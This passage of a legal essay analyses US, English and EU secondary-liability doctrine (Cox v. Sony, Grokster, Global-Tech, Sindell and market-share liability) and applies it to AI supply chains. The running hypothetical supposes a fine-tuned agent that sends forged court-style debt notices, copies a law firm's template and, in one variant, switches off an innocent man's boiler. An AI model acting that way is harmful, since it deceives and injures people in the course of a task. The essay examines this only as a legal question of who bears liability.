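Copyright owners face much the same difficulty as the victims who want to sue the tool provider. The people who copy are numerous and hard to trace, while the company whose product they use is easy to find and has money. American courts responded with *contributory infringement*, which makes one party liable for another's infringement of a copyright or patent. Congress added rules for it to the patent statute in 1952, but the Copyright Act does not mention it, so in copyright cases judges have had to decide what intent makes a supplier liable and how an owner can prove it. Suppliers rarely announce that they want customers to infringe, so the proof usually comes from what they sell and how they sell it.

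### Video recorders and file sharing

In the first contributory infringement case to reach the U.S. Supreme Court, an advertisement served as proof of intent. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes how the Kalem Company made a fifteen-minute film of the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold copies to dealers. In 1911 the Court assumed that the film itself was lawful and that only public showings infringed copyright. Kalem had not shown the film, but it was liable because it had advertised the film for that purpose.

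In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony because customers used its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a maker is not liable merely for selling a product that is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Some copyright owners, including the sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, didn't object to it, and the Court held that even when an owner did object, the recording was *fair use*, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. Sony was therefore not liable, although it knew in a general way that some customers would infringe.

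In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this rule did not protect Grokster and StreamCast, two companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. *Sony* stops a court from presuming intent from the product alone, but the court can still consider other evidence of intent. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. The lack of filters alone would not have been enough. The Court did not require proof that the companies' messages had reached the people who infringed, because the messages mattered mainly as evidence of the companies' intent.

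Most copyright owners relied on an easier rule from *Gershwin* (1971), in which a federal appeals court in New York said that anyone who knows of an infringement and materially contributes to it is liable. Other appeals courts adopted this test, under which an owner could tell a supplier about an infringer and win if the supplier did nothing.

### The $1 billion verdict against Cox

The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet service to about six million subscribers. A group of record companies, including Sony Music, hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal song sharing and traces it to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection but not the person using it.

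Cox banned infringement in its contracts and responded to notices with escalating warnings and suspensions. After 13 notices, it might terminate a subscriber. The record companies pointed out that it had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A Virginia jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, set aside the amount but upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying subscribers it knew were infringing.

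On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, by encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it no longer makes a provider liable. Cox met neither test for intent, because it had discouraged infringement and internet access has substantial lawful uses.

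The record companies also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. They argued that Congress would have had little reason to offer that protection if providers could not be liable for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the Act only creates defences, and that it expressly prevents courts from holding a provider's failure to qualify for them against the provider.

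### What the Court means by intent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with the limit to two kinds of proof. *Grokster* had left room for other common-law rules of fault, and she would have applied one of them, aiding and abetting. Under that rule, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Her example is a person who gives someone a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The law can treat him as intending the shooting even though he may not want it to happen.

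After three notices about a family's connection, Cox could be almost certain that someone would use it to infringe again, but could not know whether that would be a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Other connections served universities, hospitals and smaller internet companies with thousands of customers each.

Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who explains that his last provider cut him off for piracy. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this but reply that the same is true of the power company and the shop that sells the cables. They defend the decision as clear and workable, but write that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

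That complaint is justified, because American tort law treats near-certain knowledge as intent and the majority does not. Read literally, the opinion also leaves out some people who want infringement. Suppose a provider's managers write to each other that they hope piracy will grow, because pirates pay for faster connections, but never say so to a customer. They want infringement, but they have encouraged nobody and their service has many lawful uses. The majority's "intent" is closer to a rule about a supplier's conduct than about its state of mind. Calling it intent is misleading, although such a rule is easier to apply and a company can check its own marketing against it.

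Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with a buyer after selling a recorder, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship that it can end when it learns what a customer is doing. The majority took its two categories from Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, which had the support of only three justices and did not present them as the only possibilities. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* adds that the majority opinion never mentions *Gershwin*, the source of the rule it discarded.

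Cox was not liable under either opinion, but the choice between them could matter for an AI company. A tool provider usually has a separate account for each business customer and may be able to read what the customer's agent sent, so it could know who was infringing and how. In that case, Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not excuse the provider, though the majority's reason probably would.

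### Ignorance and encouragement in patent law

Thomas modelled his two kinds of proof on the patent statute, so patent cases suggest how courts may apply them. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features and sold its version to an American retailer. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to look for patents its fryer might infringe but did not tell him it had copied SEB's design.

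The Supreme Court held that a company induces patent infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent, and that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. Pentalpha, the company in the case, took such a step when it did not tell its own lawyer that its product was a copy. A company fine-tuning a model might be wilfully blind if it saw the model produce a fake legal threat in the first test and then ordered staff to stop testing.

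Knowledge alone does not make a company liable for inducement, as the court confirmed in *Hikma v. Amarin* on 4 June 2026. Amarin makes the heart drug Vascepa. Hikma sold a generic version with a *skinny label*, which listed a use that was no longer under patent and omitted one that still was. Amarin argued that Hikma's label, website and press releases nevertheless encouraged doctors to prescribe the generic for the patented use.

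The justices unanimously rejected the claim, for reasons set out in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Reverses Federal Circuit in Hikma*. Some of the statements had an innocent explanation, such as the rule that a generic's label must otherwise match the original, or the industry's habit of calling such a product "generic Vascepa". Omissions could not count as encouragement. The Court called the remaining statements, such as side-effect warnings in a leaflet, "implausibly roundabout ways to induce medical providers to infringe" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Long Live the Skinny Label*, 2026).

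The test is what the supplier did to encourage infringement, not merely how a reader might understand its words. According to Law360's *High Courts Hikma Decision Reshapes Skinny Label Suits* (2026), the encouragement need not be express but must be clear and affirmative. Because *Hikma* builds on *Cox*, Mayer Brown expects it to matter in copyright cases too (*Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement*, 2026).

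### When nobody performs the whole act

Patent law also has the nearest parallel to an act divided among several parties. Akamai had rights to a patented method of delivering web pages through a network of servers. One step was to mark, or "tag", the parts of a website that the network should deliver. Akamai's competitor Limelight carried out the other steps but left customers to tag their own pages, so no single party performed the whole method. A jury awarded Akamai more than $40 million in 2008, and the parties fought over the verdict for years.

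Akamai argued that Limelight had at least induced infringement. In *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that no one can be liable for inducement unless someone infringes directly, which requires one party to perform every step of the patented method or be legally responsible for every step. The justices acknowledged that companies might escape liability by dividing the steps between them. They blamed this on the narrow rule that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used to decide when one party is responsible for another's steps.

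In 2015 the Federal Circuit widened its rule. A company is now responsible for another party's step if it directs or controls that step, for instance by making a benefit conditional on the step and deciding how or when the other party performs it. Limelight required customers by contract to tag their pages if they wanted to use its service, and it instructed them how to do so, so the court reinstated the verdict. The court added that parties are responsible for each other's steps if they form a "joint enterprise", which requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right of control. This doctrine is different from joint enterprise in English criminal law.

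The wider rule could apply to an AI chain. If the fine-tuner will not start an agent until the user has uploaded a list of debtors in a set format and connected a messaging account, a court could treat those steps as the fine-tuner's own. But the rule attributes acts, and direct patent infringement requires no guilty state of mind. Combining the steps would help to show who produced the forged notices, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

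Such a rule is also less necessary in tort law. The Supreme Court pointed out in the 2014 decision that when several people's acts combine to injure someone, the injury has happened regardless of who did which part. So the debtors who paid $200 have suffered a loss even if no single party carried out the whole fraud. A method patent, however, gives its owner rights only over the complete method.

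### AI copyright cases after *Cox*

*Cox* quickly affected the lawsuits against AI companies. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that Microsoft had helped OpenAI infringe and that both companies had helped any users who infringed through the models' output. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan allowed both contributory claims to proceed because the newspaper had plausibly alleged material contribution.

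After *Cox* ruled out that theory, The New York Times offered to drop the claim about users in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). It also asked to add new allegations that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had given it services tailored to infringement. The public version of the filing blacks out most of the supporting facts.

On 6 August 2026, Stein refused on procedural grounds to let the newspapers add a new contributory infringement claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reproduces the end of his order, which also dismissed for good The Times's and the Daily News group's material-contribution claims about users. According to a later Microsoft brief (2026), Stein reasoned that the newspapers could have pleaded inducement and tailoring from the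 start, and that adding them now would reopen the exchange of evidence about Microsoft's intent. He did not decide what Microsoft had intended. The two newspaper groups then dropped their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft.

A group of authors refused to drop their contributory infringement claim, and in September Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss it. The authors allege that Microsoft built a "bespoke" supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. Microsoft replies that it tailored the machine to training, not to infringement, since OpenAI could have used it to train on licensed books or works out of copyright. That is a strong argument under *Cox*.

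A supplier's contributory liability can depend on whether a court looks at the whole product or at one feature. Authors alleged that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models contained scripts that downloaded The Pile, a large dataset that included their books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the court focused on the scripts and let the contributory claim proceed, based only on the authors' allegations. A company with a lawful general-purpose product may still be at risk if it adds a small feature that has little use except infringement.

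Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal have urged a California court not to let the image-generation company Midjourney use the *Cox* ruling to narrow their lawsuit. The studios argue that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

These claims all depend on someone having infringed directly. If training on copyrighted works was fair use, Microsoft cannot have contributed to an infringement by helping with it. In September, the parties in the OpenAI litigation asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

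### The copied template

The agent in the debt case copied a law firm's template, which may infringe the firm's copyright if the template is original enough. In the United States, a party can be a direct infringer without knowing that it is infringing. The user is the most likely direct infringer because its agent made the copies. The user would argue that it never chose to copy anything, and American courts do look for some deliberate act of copying. Suppose the law firm wins that argument.

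The three suppliers are still safe from a contributory claim because the model, the debt-collection service and the connector all have substantial lawful uses, and none of the suppliers encouraged anyone to copy. If the law firm complained to the tool provider a hundred times and the provider did nothing, the provider would be in Cox's position. Collecting the payments would probably not make the provider liable either. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that card companies were not liable for processing payments to websites accused of infringement, and Ochoa thinks *Cox* reinforces that decision.

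*Vicarious liability* is a greater risk for the fine-tuner. It requires no intent, only the ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement. *Cox* did not change this test. The company had already defeated the vicarious liability claim in the Fourth Circuit because its subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. A fine-tuner that can switch the agent off and takes 10 per cent of everything the agent collects is more exposed than one that charges $500 a month.

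Contributory liability could also return if the fine-tuner changed its product or its marketing.

| What the fine-tuner does | Is it contributorily liable for copying the template in the United States? |
|---|---|
| Advertises "reminders that never give up" | No, because nothing in the advertisement encourages copying |
| Advertises "letters that look like they come from a court" | Probably not, because the advertisement encourages forgery but not copying a law firm's work |
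| Advertises "letters copied from the best law firms" | Probably, by inducement |
| Adds a feature whose only function is to copy law firms' templates without permission | Probably, if the court looks at the feature alone |

The advertisement about letters from a court is much more damaging to the fine-tuner outside copyright law. There is no ordinary business reason to make a private demand look like a court document, though the fine-tuner might say that it only meant a formal layout. A user who buys the service because of the advertisement presumably wants to deceive debtors, so there is now a guilty user, which the original case lacked. The fine-tuner has then encouraged the fraud as well as helped with it, so it can no longer claim the indifference that protected the platforms in *Taamneh*. If the user never saw the advertisement and didn't know what the letters looked like, the advertisement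 would still be evidence of what the fine-tuner wanted, much as the messages in *Grokster* were evidence of intent. A prosecutor might then treat the user as an innocent agent and the fine-tuner as the principal.

English copyright law gives an advertisement less weight. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), a record company sued Amstrad, which had advertised its twin-deck cassette recorder as a way to copy tapes. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised infringement, because it gave buyers the power to copy but did not claim to give them the right. It was also not liable for inducing infringement, because an inducement generally has to be aimed at an individual and lead to a particular infringement, and an advertisement to the public did not do this.

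European Union law can be stricter than *Cox* about knowledge. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a platform may itself infringe if it knows that a particular protected work is illegally available on its site and does not promptly remove or block it.

### How far the rule reaches

*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, and the majority gave reasons particular to that statute: Congress had not mentioned secondary liability, and patent law offered a close model. *Cox* does not bind a state court deciding whether someone aided and abetted a fraud. Defendants will probably cite it anyway, alongside *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, as evidence that the Supreme Court is reluctant to hold ordinary suppliers liable because they knew about their customers' wrongs. *Global-Tech* applies more widely. The Court took the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law, and federal courts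 now use the *Global-Tech* test in criminal cases too.

The rule in *Cox* may not cover trade marks. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trade mark. This is close to the standard that *Cox* rejected for copyright, but the majority in *Cox* did not mention *Inwood*. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge the *Inwood* standard. For now, the law firm in the debt case might do better to complain about the use of its name than about the copying of its template. If the name is a protected trade mark and the forged notices use it, a tool provider that keeps serving the user after a detailed complaint could be liable in the United States, though not for the notices' copied text.

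A statute can also make knowledge sufficient. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which covers consumer debts, prohibits designing and supplying a form knowing that someone will use it to make a consumer falsely believe that someone other than the creditor is helping to collect the debt. Congress was thinking of printed letters that collection agencies sold to creditors. If the fine-tuner knew that its model wrote notices in the names of courts and law firms, a judge would have to decide whether supplying the model amounts to designing and supplying a form.

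## Market-share liability

The rules so far apply when the victim can name the company whose product or service was involved. Sometimes several companies sold much the same thing, and nobody can tell which one supplied the item that did the damage. Under *market-share liability*, an American court divides the damages among the makers in proportion to their sales. The idea comes from lawsuits over a hunting accident and, later, a pregnancy drug.

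### Two careless hunters

In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. When a bird flew up, both men fired at it in Summers's direction from 75 yards away, and a pellet lodged in his right eye. Both used the same kind of gun and size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. Under the ordinary civil standard of proof, Summers would have lost against both.

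In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the defendants. Both hunters had been careless towards Summers, so each had to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss. If the court had required Summers to prove which of them shot him, both would have escaped liability, although one of them had certainly done it. Some earlier courts had reached the same result by treating careless hunters as if they had acted in concert, but the California judges thought that reasoning was strained.

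Lawyers now call this rule *alternative liability*. It might help the woman who paid $200 after receiving a false notice from one of two unconnected firms' agents, but she would have to prove that both firms had been careless. In *Garcia v. Joseph Vince Co.* (1978), another California case, a man was injured by a defective sabre that was then mixed up with others, so he could not tell which of two manufacturers had made it. Only one of them was thought to have made a defective sabre. He lost against both because the court would not put the burden of proof on a company that might have done nothing wrong.

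### The drug with two hundred makers

From the 1940s until 1971, American companies sold a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol, or DES, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer, at least ten years after exposure. By then few families could find out which company had made the mother's pills, because every company used the same formula and pharmacists usually filled a prescription with whatever they had in stock.

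Judith Sindell, who blamed DES for a malignant tumour, could not use the rule about the hunters. About 200 companies had made the drug and only five were still before the court, so the one responsible might well not be among them. She also alleged that the companies had acted together, since they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The judges answered that businesses routinely do this and that it does not show a common plan.

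In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed Sindell's claim to go ahead anyway, by four votes to three. The majority used each company's share of sales, rather than the number of companies, to measure the chance that it had supplied the pills. Sindell asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90 per cent of the DES on the market. If so, there was only a 10 per cent chance that a company outside that group had made the pills.

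A victim can use the rule if all the defendants made the product from an identical formula, she cannot identify the maker through no fault of her own, and she sues the makers of a "substantial share" of what her mother might have taken. The burden then shifts to the companies. Each of them pays the following amount unless it proves that it could not have made the pills:

*payment = the victim's damages × the company's share of the market*

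One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. The majority declined to say how large a "substantial" share must be, although a law review article had suggested 75 to 80 per cent. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that a single company's 10 per cent share of national sales was not substantial.

The formula is meant to be fair over many cases. Suppose a company made a fifth of all DES, and 100 victims each lost $100,000. With perfect records, the company would pay full damages in about 20 cases, for a total of about $2 million. Under the formula, it pays a fifth of the damages in all 100 cases, which is also $2 million.

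Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay a woman whom it almost certainly had not harmed. He also thought the legislature should decide on so large a change, and the highest courts of Missouri and Iowa later refused to hold companies liable when victims could not identify the maker. His objection is correct about any single case. The majority's reply works only if there are many victims and each company's share of them roughly matches its share of sales. That was reasonable to assume for DES, which 1.5 to 3 million women took while pregnant.

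### How the states differ

Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York when the state's highest court adopted its own version of the rule in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989). The court used each company's share of the national market, mainly for practical reasons. In California, arguments over shares in smaller areas had gone on for years before national figures were adopted, and many of the New York plaintiffs' mothers had taken the drug in other states.

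A company with strong sales in Texas and weak sales in New York will then pay too much in New York. The judges accepted that a company's payments would not match the harm it had caused in the state. They based liability on the risk each company had created for the public as a whole, so a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy could not escape liability even by proving that this plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pills. The majority thought a company should not avoid paying just because its pills happened to have a memorable shape.

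Judge Mollen disagreed. He would have released any company that could prove its innocence and held the rest *jointly and severally liable*, so that each owed the victim the whole loss and could then claim contributions from the others. The majority preferred *several liability*, under which each company owes only its own share. Mollen has the better argument about innocent companies, because uncertainty is the only good reason for dropping the ordinary requirement of causation, and no uncertainty remains about a company that has proved its innocence.

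In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California chose several liability, under which each company pays only its own share of the damages. If a company had gone out of business, the victim lost that company's share. The plaintiffs proposed increasing the remaining companies' payments to fill the gap, but the court refused because companies would then pay for more harm than they had probably caused.

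| State | Can a maker escape by proving that it did not supply the item? | Which market counts? | Does the victim recover everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | In practice, the national market | Only if she sues every maker and all of them can pay |
| New York | No, if it sold DES for use in pregnancy | The national market | Only if she sues every maker and all of them can pay |
| Washington | Yes | Whichever fits the case, from one pharmacy to the whole country | Often, because makers that cannot prove their shares may have to cover the gap |
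| Wisconsin | Yes | Market share is one factor, along with the maker's testing and warnings | Possibly, even from one maker sued alone |

The Dutch Supreme Court was more generous to victims than most of these states. In 1992 it held that each DES maker could be liable for the whole loss unless the maker proved it had not supplied the pills.

### Holding a whole industry responsible

Eight years before *Sindell*, a federal judge in New York considered making an entire industry jointly liable. Blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite, had injured thirteen children in twelve accidents. The explosions often destroyed the markings that would have identified the manufacturer. The families sued six companies that made up nearly the whole American industry, and their trade association.

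The families alleged that the association had collected figures on such accidents, which numbered about a hundred a year. They also alleged that the companies had discussed printing a warning on each cap, decided against it and lobbied against laws that would have required one. In *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont De Nemours & Co.* (1972), Judge Weinstein of the District Court for the Eastern District of New York refused to dismiss the case. He held that if the companies had jointly controlled the risk, the families needed to show only that one of the six had probably made each cap. The companies would then have to prove which of them had not made it.

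This theory, *enterprise liability*, treats the industry's shared safety standard as a cause of the injury. Weinstein warned that what was fair for "five or ten producers" might be quite unfair for thousands. The California judges declined to apply it to DES because there were too many companies, no trade association had taken over their safety decisions, and federal regulators had set many of the standards. Weinstein's ruling did little for the children, whose claims he later sent to courts around the country. The claims whose outcomes *Sindell* records all failed for other reasons.

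The most capable AI models come from about as few companies as the blasting caps did. Several of these companies belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that shares safety research, but sharing research is very different from deciding together to leave out a safeguard. A victim who could prove such a decision would have a much stronger claim, though she might then also be able to prove an ordinary agreement. Fine-tuners are far too numerous and varied for the theory to apply to them.

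### Lead paint in Wisconsin

Most American courts have kept market-share liability to DES. Wisconsin went beyond DES in the case of Steven Thomas, who was born in 1990 and suffered lead poisoning in two old houses in Milwaukee. He sued seven companies that had made white lead carbonate, a paint pigment, or had taken over companies that did. Their products had differed slightly in chemical composition, and someone could have painted the walls at any time from 1900 until a federal ban in 1978, a much longer period of uncertainty than the nine months of a mother's pregnancy in a DES daughter's case.

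In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed Thomas to go to trial on a theory called *risk contribution*, which it had developed for DES cases. He still had to prove that he had swallowed lead pigment, that it had injured him, that the companies had made or sold that type of pigment while the houses where he had lived were standing, and that either the companies had been negligent or the pigment was defective. Each company could then avoid liability by showing that it had not sold the pigment at the relevant time or in the area. The roughly $324,000 Thomas had already received from his landlords' insurers did not bar his claim, because a landlord who neglects peeling paint and a company that sells poisonous pigment commit separate wrongs.

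The companies also argued that they had not controlled the risk, since paint manufacturers decided how much pigment to use. The court replied that the pigment was poisonous from the moment the companies made it. The developer in the debt case could use the companies' argument with more success, because its base model was not prone to forgery before the fine-tuner trained it, and that training may have created most of the danger.

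In 2010 a federal trial judge held that applying the decision would violate a pigment company's constitutional right to due process. Marquette Law School's *How Toxic is Thomas?* (2010) discusses that ruling. The state legislature ruled out the theory for lead paint in 2011 and tried to make the change retroactive. In 2014 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the trial judge. The court also found that the retroactive part of the law would violate Wisconsin's constitution, as Hamilton Consulting explains.

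*Thomas* gave victims a favourable rule, but they were still struggling to collect sixteen years later. About 170 lead-paint suits followed the decision, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint Verdict* (2021). Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment against three companies. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit overturned it, ruling for one company outright and ordering a new trial for the other two.

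### English law and the risk to this victim

England has no market-share rule. The closest equivalent is the exception from *Fairchild* (2002), under which materially increasing a worker's risk of mesothelioma is enough for liability. *Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned a man who had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of them by then insolvent, and for short periods when he was self-employed. The House of Lords held that under the exception each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created.

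Under that proportionate rule, a victim whose other employers had disappeared would bear most of the loss. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within three months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss, with a right to claim contributions from the others. The proportionate rule still applies to some other diseases, and the Court of Appeal has applied it to lung cancer.

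*Barker* resembles market-share liability, but it measures the risk to one particular victim. In *Fairchild*, Lord Hoffmann distinguished *Sindell* on the ground that every employer that exposed a worker to asbestos added to his risk, whereas other companies' sales of the same drug do not increase the danger to a woman who takes one company's pills. He did not decide how to treat the DES cases. *Fairchild* might therefore help a debtor who received threats from several agents, but an English court would have to extend the law to help one whose notices all came from a single unidentified model.

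### What sales figures cannot prove

Market-share liability helps a victim who does not know which wrongdoer harmed her. She must still prove that the companies did something wrong or that their product was defective. The plaintiffs in *Brown* also tried to sue for fraud, alleging that the DES makers had knowingly lied about the drug's safety. The Supreme Court of California unanimously held that a plaintiff who relies on market share cannot sue for fraud. Fraud depends on what a particular company knew or intended, and nobody can work that out from its sales.

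For the same reason, the doctrine cannot fill the gap in the original debt case. The victims know all four parties, and each party contributed to the notices. In a DES case, one company supplied the pills that injured the woman, and the others had nothing to do with her injury. The four parties also do not compete in the same market, so there is no common set of sales from which to calculate their shares. If several of them are liable, a court will divide the loss between them under the rules on contribution.

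### Three models and no logs

The doctrine becomes relevant if the facts change. Suppose the user ran a fine-tuned model on its own computers and has lost its logs, along with any record of which model it used. Investigators narrow the possibilities to three near-identical models, made by unconnected fine-tuners with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. Suppose also that all three fine-tuners were careless, and that the court allows a claim for purely financial loss, which American negligence law often bars.

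The victims lost $60,000 in total, and California's formula would require the fine-tuners to pay $30,000, $18,000 and $12,000. If the second were insolvent, the victims would recover $42,000, or $140 for each person who lost $200. In Washington, the fine-tuners would start with equal shares of $20,000. If the smallest proved its actual market share, it would owe $12,000, and the other two would owe $24,000 each if they could not prove theirs.

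The victims should prefer the hunters' rule. There are only three possible sources, and the victims can sue all three, so they have a good argument that each careless fine-tuner owes the full $60,000. The insolvency would then cost them nothing as long as one of the others could pay. Market-share liability is a fallback for cases where there are too many makers or the victims cannot sue some of them.

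Market-share liability also fits a single incident badly. All 300 victims received notices from the same model, so two of the three fine-tuners would pay for harm they had not contributed to. DES companies could expect such errors to even out across thousands of cases. Here they would even out only if many other users had similar accidents and lost their records too.

### The proposal to use it for AI

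Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that American courts should consider market-share liability when a victim cannot tell which company's AI caused the harm. A few very large companies dominate the industry, and in Lior's view their models use similar methods. Some harm, such as from AI-assisted gene editing or facial recognition, may also take years to appear, as it did with the drug DES. The prospect of liability might encourage companies to track their products. Other scholars had already suggested the doctrine for self-driving vehicles.

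Delay is the strongest of these reasons, because records disappear and companies close. The number of companies matters less, because a victim with only a few possible defendants may be able to use the hunters' rule. Lior also argues on moral grounds that companies in one industry learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards, so all of them are partly responsible for a flawed product. This argument is closer to enterprise liability than to *Sindell*, where the court refused to hold companies liable merely for imitating one another.

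Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine to products that are not interchangeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because guns are not identical and their makers had marketed them differently. Fine-tuners could make a similar argument about their training data and methods.

In *Thomas*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court borrowed three meanings of "interchangeable" from the legal scholar Allen Rostron, and whether AI models qualify may depend on which meaning is used. The first is that the products do the same job, which is true of three models that all write debt-collection letters. The second is that they are impossible to tell apart. This is less certain when there are 4,000 notices to study, because an expert could give each model the same instructions and compare its wording with the original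 notices. The third is that the products all carry the same risk.

The last meaning matters most, because a company's share of sales reflects its share of the danger only if the products are equally dangerous. Every milligram of DES was equally dangerous, but two fine-tuned models can share a base model and still behave quite differently under pressure. Suppose that in tests the market leader's model forges notices in 2 runs out of 100, and each of the other two models does so in 10. Multiplying each market share by the rate of forgery gives 100, 300 and 200. On that basis the leader would owe $10,000 instead of $30,000, while the others would owe $30,000 and $20,000. A Wisconsin jury could consider such tests, but California's formula cannot include them.

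### Free downloads and missing records

Market share is hard to measure when models are free. If a court counted revenue, a fine-tuner that gave its model away would owe nothing and its paid competitors would owe everything. Counting downloads could shift most of the liability to the free model's fine-tuner, and it would give a download by a student who never opened the file the same weight as one by a collection agency that used the model to send a million letters. The number of letters each model wrote would be a better measure, but a fine-tuner cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

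The court would also have to decide which models belong to the market. DES had uses outside pregnancy, and the New York judges excluded companies that had sold it only for those other uses. A court could similarly count only models that firms use to collect debts. But a general-purpose model can write a debt-collection letter without special training, so its developer might belong to the market without intending to.

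Good records would usually make market-share liability unnecessary. If the fine-tuner runs the model on its own servers, its invoices and account data should identify the customer even after the customer's logs are gone. The tool provider may also have copies of the messages. The doctrine is therefore most useful for freely downloaded models, when no one but the user has records of their use.

Whether liability would encourage record-keeping, as Lior hopes, also depends on which state's rule applies. In California, a fine-tuner with good records could prove that the user never had its model, and pay nothing. Under New York's DES rule, the same proof would not help, so the fine-tuner would have less reason to keep records.

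An older California case may suit missing logs better. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although the law required one, and nobody saw what happened. The court made the hotel disprove causation because its negligence had removed the likely witness. A court could treat a missing log the same way if a company had a duty to keep it and the log would have shown how the harm happened. The burden would then fall on the company that lost the evidence, and its competitors would not have to pay damages based on their market share.

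## Negligence and product liability along the AI chain

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless, and caused her loss through that carelessness. She does not have to prove that the defendant wanted the harm, agreed to it or knew who else was involved. In a product liability claim, she may not have to prove carelessness if she can show that a product was defective. Each party in an AI chain can therefore be liable for its own contribution to a harm that nobody intended.

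### Duty and breach

The victims in the debt case would struggle with the first step, showing that they were owed a duty of care. American and English courts readily recognise a duty to avoid foreseeable injury to people and damage to property, but seldom a duty to protect strangers from *pure economic loss*, the loss of money alone. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender that relied on them lost its money. New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty in negligence. The 300 people who paid $200 each also lost only money, and they had never dealt with the developer, the fine-tuner or the tool provider.

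A different harm shows how the rest of negligence law works. Suppose the user rents out boilers and has connected its agent to the remote controls. To speed up a payment, the agent switches off the boiler of a man who in fact owes nothing. His pipes freeze and burst in the January cold, and the flood does $20,000 of damage to his home. Because the damage is physical, a court would much more readily find a duty of care.

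The next step is to decide whether each party took reasonable precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard:

*B < P × L*

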